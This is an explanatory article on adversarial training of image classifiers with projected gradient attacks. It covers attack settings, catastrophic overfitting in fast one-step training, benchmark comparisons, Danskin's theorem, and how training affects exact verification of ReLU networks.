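# Adversarial training with projected gradient attacks, and how it affects the exact verification of classifiers

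## Robust classification: the task and its terms

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. For each training image, an attack searches for a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, and the network trains on that copy. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps to raise the network's loss and brings it back whenever it moves beyond an allowed distance from the original. An exact verifier is a program that checks the trained network on one image at a time. Given enough time, it either proves that no allowed change to the image alters the predicted class or finds a change that does.

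A network that resists every attack tried so far may still have a weakness nobody has found. An exact verifier could determine whether it does, but on many networks the verifier runs out of time, and how often this happens depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### A ReLU classifier and its margin

Most of the work on this question uses image classifiers built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. The network takes an image $x$ as a list of pixel values and alternates linear maps with ReLUs:

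$$z_0 = x, \qquad \hat z_i = W_i z_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0)$$

Training sets the weights $W_i$ and the biases $b_i$. The inputs to the ReLUs of layer $i$, written $\hat z_i$, are called pre-activations. The last layer has no ReLU. Its output $f(x)$ is a list of scores, one per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks also fit this description, because a convolution is a linear map with repeated weights.

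For an image with correct class $y$, the margin at an altered image $x'$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x')$$

Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 5.1 for "3", 3.9 for "8", and lower scores for the other digits. The margin is 1.2. If a change to the pixels moves the first two scores to 4.4 and 4.6, the margin becomes −0.2 and the prediction becomes "8".

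Most of the evidence comes from experiments on two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Adversarial examples and the allowed set

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

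*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a tiny chosen change to an image can do what a huge random one does not. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels with average weight size $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the change is 3.92. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.14. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their one-step version, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of the loss gradient. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it raised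 the error of one MNIST network to 89.4%. After training on such examples, the same kind of network had an error of 17.9% against the attack. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

Any claim of robustness needs a definition of what the attacker may do, often called a threat model. The standard one allows every pixel to move, independently of the others, by at most a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, so long as the result is still a valid image:

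$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x'_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every pixel } i \,\}$$

The first condition describes the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$, since the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any pixel. The second restricts the ball to images whose pixel values lie between pure black and pure white.

On MNIST the usual radii run from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.1 a pixel can move by about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white, and at 0.3 by about 76, which a person would notice. The digits stay legible because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, MNIST pixels are nearly binary. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so the stroke still stands out from its background. At some larger radius the task stops making sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Deep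 Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

Photographs have no such slack. On CIFAR-10 the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255, which let each colour value of each pixel move by two or eight steps out of 255. (Some papers, Mądry and colleagues' among them, count in steps and write the larger radius simply as 8.)

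The ball is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel doesn't affect how a person reads it, but it may turn pixels along the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change far larger than any ball in use allows. Mądry and colleagues call better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is still used partly because linear inequalities describe it, and verifiers handle those well.

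### Robust accuracy from above and from below

A network is robust at $x$ if the margin stays positive everywhere in $B_\varepsilon(x)$. True robust accuracy is the share of test images at which this holds. The ball includes the unaltered image, so any image the network misclassifies counts as a failure, and true robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

Nobody can measure this quantity by trying every allowed image. An attack instead searches the ball for one image with a negative margin. If it finds one, the network is not robust there. If it finds none, such an image may still exist. The share of images that are still classified correctly under an attack (the empirical robust accuracy) is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and it falls as the attack improves. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and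 the same network kept 95.6% accuracy under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Verified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves robust within its time limit. It is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because an image may be robust even if the verifier doesn't complete a proof.

Suppose a test set has 100 images, and an attack succeeds on 10 of them. A verifier then checks the other 90, proves 70 robust, and runs out of time on 20. Empirical robust accuracy is 90% and verified accuracy is 70%. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere in that range, because all, some, or none of the 20 undecided images could be robust. A better attack that succeeds on 5 of them lowers the upper bound to 85%, and a longer time limit that yields 8 more proofs raises the lower bound to 78%, though the network stays the same.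 A verified accuracy of 70% can thus belong to a network that isn't very robust or to a more robust one that is slow to verify.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) tested a small convolutional MNIST network, adversarially trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and gave their verifier up to 1,200 seconds for the main search on each image. PGD found adversarial examples for 4.10% of the 10,000 test images. The verifier found them for 4.21%, including 11 images that PGD had missed, and proved robustness for 92.79%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 92.79% and 95.79%, with 3% of the images undecided.

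The upper bound was close to the verifier's own figure in that case, but it isn't always. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image was robust for another network, which its makers had trained at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ by minimising a computed upper bound on the loss. PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.78%, but the true value was 51.02%. An attack that looks reliable at a small radius can overstate robustness by almost ten percentage points at a large one.

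Terms vary between papers, and "adversarial accuracy" is easy to misread. Tjeng and colleagues use it for the true robust accuracy, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses it for the accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound on what complete verification could reach.

### Exact and incomplete verifiers

Incomplete verifiers cannot decide some images, however long they run. Such a verifier replaces the set of scores that the network can produce over the ball with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, the network is proved robust over the ball. If another class scores higher at some point in that set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those scores. The guarantees can be very weak for a network that was not trained to suit the method.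 On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best of the incomplete methods they compared could guarantee robustness over less than half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

An exact verifier, also called complete, works with the true set of scores. Under a time limit it also leaves images undecided, but more time resolves more of them. In the annual competition for these tools, each instance consists of a network, a property to check (for example, robustness of one image at a given $\varepsilon$) and a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

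Exact verification is not quite exact in practice, because the mathematics assumes real numbers and computers round. The organisers of the 2026 competition had to tighten their rules for this reason. A counterexample that meets the output condition only to within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

The ReLU makes exact verification slow. Over the ball, a unit's pre-activation takes a range of values. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is stable. It either always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so the verifier can treat it as a linear operation. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the ReLU is unstable, and an exact verifier may have to consider the two cases separately.

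A made-up unit has pre-activation $2x_1 - x_2$. With pixels at 0.5 and 0.6, its unperturbed value is 0.4. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the value ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, so the unit is stable. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it ranges from −0.2 to 1.0, so the unit is unstable. Stability therefore depends on the unit, the image and the radius.

With $n$ unstable units there are up to $2^n$ combinations of cases, though good verifiers avoid checking most of them. Because the number of combinations grows so quickly with $n$, a network with 1,000 ReLUs of which 100 need splitting is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need it, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng et al., 2018) remarks.

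### From attacks to proofs, and back to training

Research on training networks against attacks and research on proving properties of networks developed largely separately. Training with the one-step attack of 2014 worked poorly at large radii, where networks could overfit to its examples and remain vulnerable to PGD. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues recast the problem as minimising the loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each example, and used PGD to approximate that worst case. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients. As experimental evidence, they reported that PGD consistently reached similar loss values from 100,000 random starting points around an image. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

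Verification started with very small networks. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes earlier work on networks with 6 and 26 nodes. His own verifier searched over the on and off states of the units, and he tried it on handwritten digits. A few months earlier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. Their verifier still handled networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Proofs could take much longer at a larger radius. For one input to one of these networks, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

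Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used exact verification to test adversarial training in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They ran the verifier Reluplex on an MNIST network with 72 hidden units, once after standard training and once after Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and searched for the smallest input change that would produce a chosen wrong label. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. So the defence did more than defeat the attacks known at the time, at least on MNIST and for a network this small.

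Tjeng and colleagues then took exact verification to a network with over 100,000 ReLUs. They also found that verification time can depend heavily on how a network was trained, a finding on which much of the later work builds. They verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, at the same radius of 0.1. Verification took an average of 136 seconds per image for the network trained against PGD and 3.5 seconds for the one trained to minimise a computed upper bound on the loss.

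Training a network that will later be verified requires choosing the perturbation radius, the network's size and the loss to minimise. The loss is the hardest choice, because computing the exact worst-case loss at every training step takes too much computation. Adversarial training estimates it with an attack, but the estimate may be too low, since a worse perturbation may exist. Certified training uses an upper bound, or an estimate of one, and so pushes the network towards a form in which such bounds are tight. Xiao and colleagues proposed a third option, co-design, which keeps the attack but adds terms to the training loss that favour sparse weights and stable ReLUs, so that the finished network is easier to verify exactly.

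## Building the attack used in training

Adversarial training runs its attack on every image in every pass through the data, so the attack has to be fast as well as strong. The attack searches for the allowed change to an image that raises the network's loss the most, a problem called the inner maximisation. To do this, it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

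### From the gradient to a step

For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

The $\ell_\infty$ ball limits each pixel separately, so an attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. The term $g_i \delta_i$ is largest when pixel $i$ moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, however small $g_i$ is. The best change under the linear approximation, and the rise in loss it predicts, are therefore

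$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

Suppose three pixels have the gradient (0.3, −0.02, 0.1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The sign step raises the linearised loss by 0.042. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, raises it by only 0.033, because it moves the other two pixels by much less than the allowed 0.1. The sign step is best only because the threat model limits each pixel's change separately. If it limited the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, the best step would follow the gradient.

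The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the method is exact for logistic regression, because the score is linear in the pixels. Their logistic model for telling 3s from 7s had an error of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one halfway to the edge of the ball.

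The predicted gain $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ also suggests how training against the attack changes the network. Wang and Zhang (2018) argue in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* that lowering the loss at the attacked image roughly means lowering both the ordinary loss and the size of the gradient. They measured the squared length of the gradient on the CIFAR-10 test images and found an average of 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. However, a small gradient doesn't show whether the loss is flat across the whole ball or only where the attack evaluates it.

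### Projected gradient descent and its settings

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It begins at a random point $x^0$ of the ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed set. For a box, projection is just clipping: each pixel returns to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, and then to the range from 0 to 1. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

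For MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, they used 7 steps of 2. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre but less than the ball's full width, so a pixel that starts near one end of its range can't always cross to the other. They used a single random start per image in training because the next pass through the data draws a new one.

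An attack of $K$ steps takes $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with 7 steps takes about eight times as much computation as standard training, and training with 40 steps about 41 times as much. FGSM takes one step, so it only doubles the computation. Testing can use a stronger attack because it runs only once. An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts takes 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image.

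Adding steps to the attack soon makes little difference. When Wang and Zhang attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' settings, its accuracy was 51.2% under 7 steps, 47.6% under 20 and 47.2% under 100. They also trained a network against only 2 steps of size 8, which takes three pairs of forward and backward passes per update instead of eight. Its accuracy under the 100-step attack was 46.2%, one point lower than the first network's.

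A constant step size isn't the best choice either. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, replaced it with a line search, which begins with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 87.33% under ordinary 10-step PGD and 86.09% under the version with line search. Using the line search in training too raised the accuracy under ordinary PGD to 88.71%. But every trial step requires another evaluation of the loss, which is too slow for routine training, so Xiong and Hsieh trained a recurrent network with 120 parameters to produce the steps instead.

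The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With two classes, it depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, so raising the loss and lowering the margin lead to the same steps. With more classes, cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, while a margin loss uses only the highest of them. Mądry and colleagues tried both, taking their margin loss from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On MNIST, accuracy after 40 steps was 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the margin loss. On CIFAR-10, it was 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss. The choice mattered little on these networks. It can matter more on a very confident network, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, and the attack stops once the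 gradient rounds to zero.

### An attack worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to attack on paper. Its pre-activations and margin are

$$a = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2, \qquad m = 0.25 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$$

The original input is (0.5, 0.5), where both pre-activations are zero and the margin is 0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the allowed set is the square where both coordinates range from 0.4 to 0.6. To raise the loss, the attack has to push $a$ or $b$ above zero.

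Let the random start be (0.52, 0.55) and the step size 0.04.

| Point | $a$ | $b$ | Margin | Sign of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.55) | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.18 | (+1, +1) |
| (0.56, 0.59) | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.10 | (+1, +1) |
| (0.60, 0.60) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | (+1, +1) |

Only the first unit is on at the start, and its output rises with both inputs, so both inputs move up. The second step would lead to (0.60, 0.63), outside the square. Clipping returns the point to (0.60, 0.60), and a third step would leave it there.

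When PGD starts from (0.55, 0.50) instead, both units are on and the effects of $x_2$ on them cancel, so only $x_1$ changes. PGD reaches (0.60, 0.50) after two steps, again with a margin of 0.05. Every point on the right-hand edge of the square has this margin, so the attack can end at many different points with the same loss.

PGD does not move from the start (0.45, 0.48). There $a = -0.07$ and $b = -0.03$, so both units are off, the margin is 0.25 at that point and every nearby point, and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero throughout the left-hand quarter of the square, so one random start in four fails. Five independent starts would all fail about once in a thousand attempts. FGSM without a random start fails every time, because it begins at (0.5, 0.5), where both pre-activations are zero, and software usually sets the gradient of a ReLU at zero to zero.

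The successful runs show that the margin can fall to 0.05, but they don't rule out a negative margin elsewhere in the square. A verifier can check for one.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so nobody can map its loss over the ball this way. Mądry and colleagues got a partial picture by running 100,000 restarts per image on five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both standardly and adversarially trained networks. Each run continued until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

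The PGD runs reached different maxima of the loss. Two maxima were typically about as far apart as two random points of the ball, and the changes to the image that produced them were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the changes PGD found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image could not have produced them.

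Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients does much better than PGD. They compared defending against such attacks to how cryptographers secure systems against attackers with limited computing time, because, they reasoned, nearly all optimisation in machine learning follows gradients.

Random starts alone could easily miss an isolated, much higher maximum. Inside an MNIST ball, a smaller box that covers 98% of the range of each of the 784 pixels has only $0.98^{784}$ of the ball's volume, about one part in eight million, so 100,000 random points would very probably all miss it. PGD does better than random sampling because its runs can reach a maximum from far away, but it would still miss a high maximum that only nearby runs reach. The conjecture also covers only attackers who follow gradients. Exact verifiers don't have to follow gradients, and they have found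 adversarial examples that PGD missed.

Xiong and Hsieh's line search, which also uses gradients, beat 10-step PGD with a fixed step size by more than a percentage point. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns PGD with many restarts and enough steps to level off, but training rarely uses PGD in that form.

Theory supports the search only under narrow conditions. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. They showed that the gradient stays away from zero inside the ball, so every step makes progress until the search reaches the boundary. The boundary has no saddle points where the search could get stuck. Their analysis also suggests that the maxima lie closer together when the inputs and the radius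 are small, which they offer as a partial explanation for the similar loss values Mądry and colleagues saw.

The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a quadratic loss and a small Euclidean ball. It also assumes random weights, so it describes the start of training at best. The number of hidden units has to grow like $d^{5/2}$ for $d$ inputs, which for 784 pixels is about 17 million, up to a constant factor. The units are softplus, a smooth variant of the ReLU whose gradient is never zero, and this rules out flat regions like the left-hand quarter of the square. The theorem does not establish how far the local maximum lies below the highest point in the ball.

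### When the training attack is too weak

A network can fit a weak attack without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at a radius of 8. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Against FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
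| Against PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained against FGSM is almost perfectly accurate under FGSM attacks, but PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, slightly below that of the undefended network under the same attack.

The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate on attacked images than on unperturbed ones, whereas an effective attack would lower its accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the pattern it adds to the image carries information about that label. A one-step attack produces a very restricted set of patterns, and a network can learn to classify by the pattern instead of the picture.

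The network's own gradient is then unreliable for finding changes that cause errors, a condition known as gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues showed this with transfer experiments. They computed FGSM examples on a separate wide network with standard training and tested them on the network trained against FGSM. Its accuracy fell to 53.7%, compared with 95.1% when the attack used its own gradient. A one-step attack could therefore still find damaging changes, but the network's own gradient no longer led to them.

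FGSM training can work at small radii, where the loss is often close enough to linear over the ball that one step lands near the point PGD would find. At larger radii, Wang and Zhang could still train with one step by adding a random start and aiming the attack at the most likely wrong class instead of simply away from the correct one. With only these two changes, they reported robustness similar to that of multi-step training.

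### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often fails suddenly. A network can gain robustness for many epochs (passes through the data) and then lose nearly all of it within one or a few, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy on test images declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

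*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records the collapse in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. In one of these epochs, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that most of the fall happened within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80% over the same period, so someone monitoring only this accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would think training was going well.

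The simplest way to catch the collapse is to run PGD on held-out images after every epoch and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. The test attack must be strong enough. With three steps of size 2/255, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% on a network that had little accuracy left under 10 steps. Three such steps can't even reach the edge of an 8/255 ball from its centre. Pan found an earlier sign of collapse in the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which began to diverge 200 to 300 batches beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32. That lead time is less than an epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss the divergence.

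The cause of catastrophic overfitting is less settled. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to abnormal adversarial examples, which are training images on which the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the overfitting begins, and the paper reports that penalising them prevents it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the attack's pattern to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that makes a network output a chosen class. This explanation is close to the older idea of label leaking.

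Pan examined the weights by moving in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed weights. Along this line the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the model lost 69 to 77% of its robustness. Training therefore has almost no gradient that would bring the weights back. These accounts are compatible, since an attack that no longer does damage would produce all of these symptoms.

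### Remedies and the state of fast training

The remedy that needs the least computation is a random start. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reported that FGSM with random initialisation was as effective as PGD training and took much less computation. They were also the first to describe catastrophic overfitting, and suggested stopping training early when it occurs. They compared their method with "free" adversarial training, which trains on the same batch several times in a row, updates the weights each time, and carries the perturbation over from one repetition to the next. Free training still needed more than 10 hours to produce a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while standard training took minutes.

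A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. Later variants use larger noise and drop the clipping, or adapt the step size to each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, instead added a penalty, GradAlign, on differences between the gradients at neighbouring points of the ball. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, the loss is linear there and FGSM finds the true maximum, so the penalty addresses the cause of the collapse. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but each update takes much more computation. The other direct remedy is to take more steps, and Wang and Zhang found that two large steps can do nearly as well as seven small ones.

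Comparing these methods was difficult for years because papers used different networks, schedules and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them with the same 18-layer networks, 100 epochs of training, no extra data and three seeds each. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a selection of these methods under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder photograph datasets with more classes.

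| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 7,027 s |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 2,605 s |
| NuAT (penalises changes in a batch's scores) | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 2,937 s |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 5,612 s |
| FGSM with larger noise | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 1,941 s |
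| FGSM with random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 1,996 s |

The best one-step methods now come within about half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. One-step methods differ from PGD training more in reliability than in average accuracy. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but failed on the two harder datasets. FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of more than five points across seeds on CIFAR-10. GradAlign was steadier, but it took longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet.

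The table makes the unstable methods look better than they are, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. The 37.3% for plain FGSM most likely comes from a network saved before it collapsed. Weight averaging complicates the comparison too. PGD training without it reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, so when a fast method beats plain PGD training, much of the gain may come from the averaging. The ranking also depends on the test attack. LIET beats PGD training with averaged weights by 56.0% to 54.2% under 50 steps of PGD, but does worse than it under AutoAttack.

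Pan has since proposed resetting the network to the running average of its weights when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The averaged weights usually stay robust through the collapse. He combined the reset with two penalties on the difference between the scores for original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalties alone collapsed in two of four runs. None of the four runs that added the reset collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. This matches PGD training with averaged weights and takes roughly half the compute.

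By Pan's calculation, four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The result is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a limit of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. The reset can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights. A PGD check after each epoch can also miss a loss of robustness. In one run without the reset, accuracy under 10-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

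## Training the network against the attack

An attack supplies hard versions of the training images, and the network's weights then have to change so that the loss on those images falls. Standard training minimises the average loss on the original images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss in each image's ball:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

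Here $\theta$ is all the weights and biases, and the expectation averages over images $x$ with their labels $y$. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle-point problem because it minimises over the weights and maximises over the images. They trace such formulations to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions, which began in 1939.

A low value of this objective would guarantee robustness. If the highest cross-entropy in an image's ball is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. But PGD may miss the maximum, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

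### The training loop

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Move each image to a random point of its ball.
3. Run PGD from there for a fixed number of steps, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Compute the average loss at the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the attacked images as constants.
5. Update the weights with that gradient.
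6. After each epoch, attack a set of held-out images, record the accuracy, and save the weights if it is the best so far.

Step 4 needs a justification because its gradient treats the attacked image as fixed, even though different weights would have led PGD to a different image.

### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, gives conditions under which the dependence doesn't matter. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the highest loss in one image's ball and $X^*(\theta)$ for the set of images that attain it. Suppose the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ and its gradient varies continuously with both the weights and the image. Then the slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is

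$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^* \in X^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y)$$

If only one image $x^*$ attains the maximum, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y)$. Although $x^*$ moves as the weights change, this movement doesn't affect the loss to first order because $x^*$ already maximises it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, summarise the practical rule as solving the inner maximisation and backpropagating through the solution.

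The conditions don't hold for ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero, where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training should never land on one. The kinks are probably harmless in practice, but the points an attack reaches aren't random. In the previous section's hand-worked example, the first run of PGD ended exactly on a kink, with one pre-activation equal to zero.

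PGD also doesn't find the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which PGD's answer is the maximum, so the update at least lowers the loss at the attack PGD found. This gives no assurance about the rest of the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that the weight update can be misleading if the inner search's solutions are far from optimal, and notes that people usually stop that search early.

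Even when the attack finds an exact worst-case image, the gradient there can mislead training. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst-case image lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that this loss rises in the direction of the gradient, which doesn't imply that it falls in the opposite direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step fails to lower the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

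A made-up case with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two attacked copies of an image tie for the worst, with losses

$$L_1 = 1 + \theta_1 + 2\theta_2, \qquad L_2 = 1 + \theta_1 - 2\theta_2$$

At $\theta = (0, 0)$ both losses are 1. The gradient at the first copy is (1, 2), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers $L_1$ to 0.5 but raises $L_2$, and therefore the worst case, to 1.3. A smaller step also raises the worst case, to 1.15 at half the size. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of size 0.1 against it lowers both losses to 0.9.

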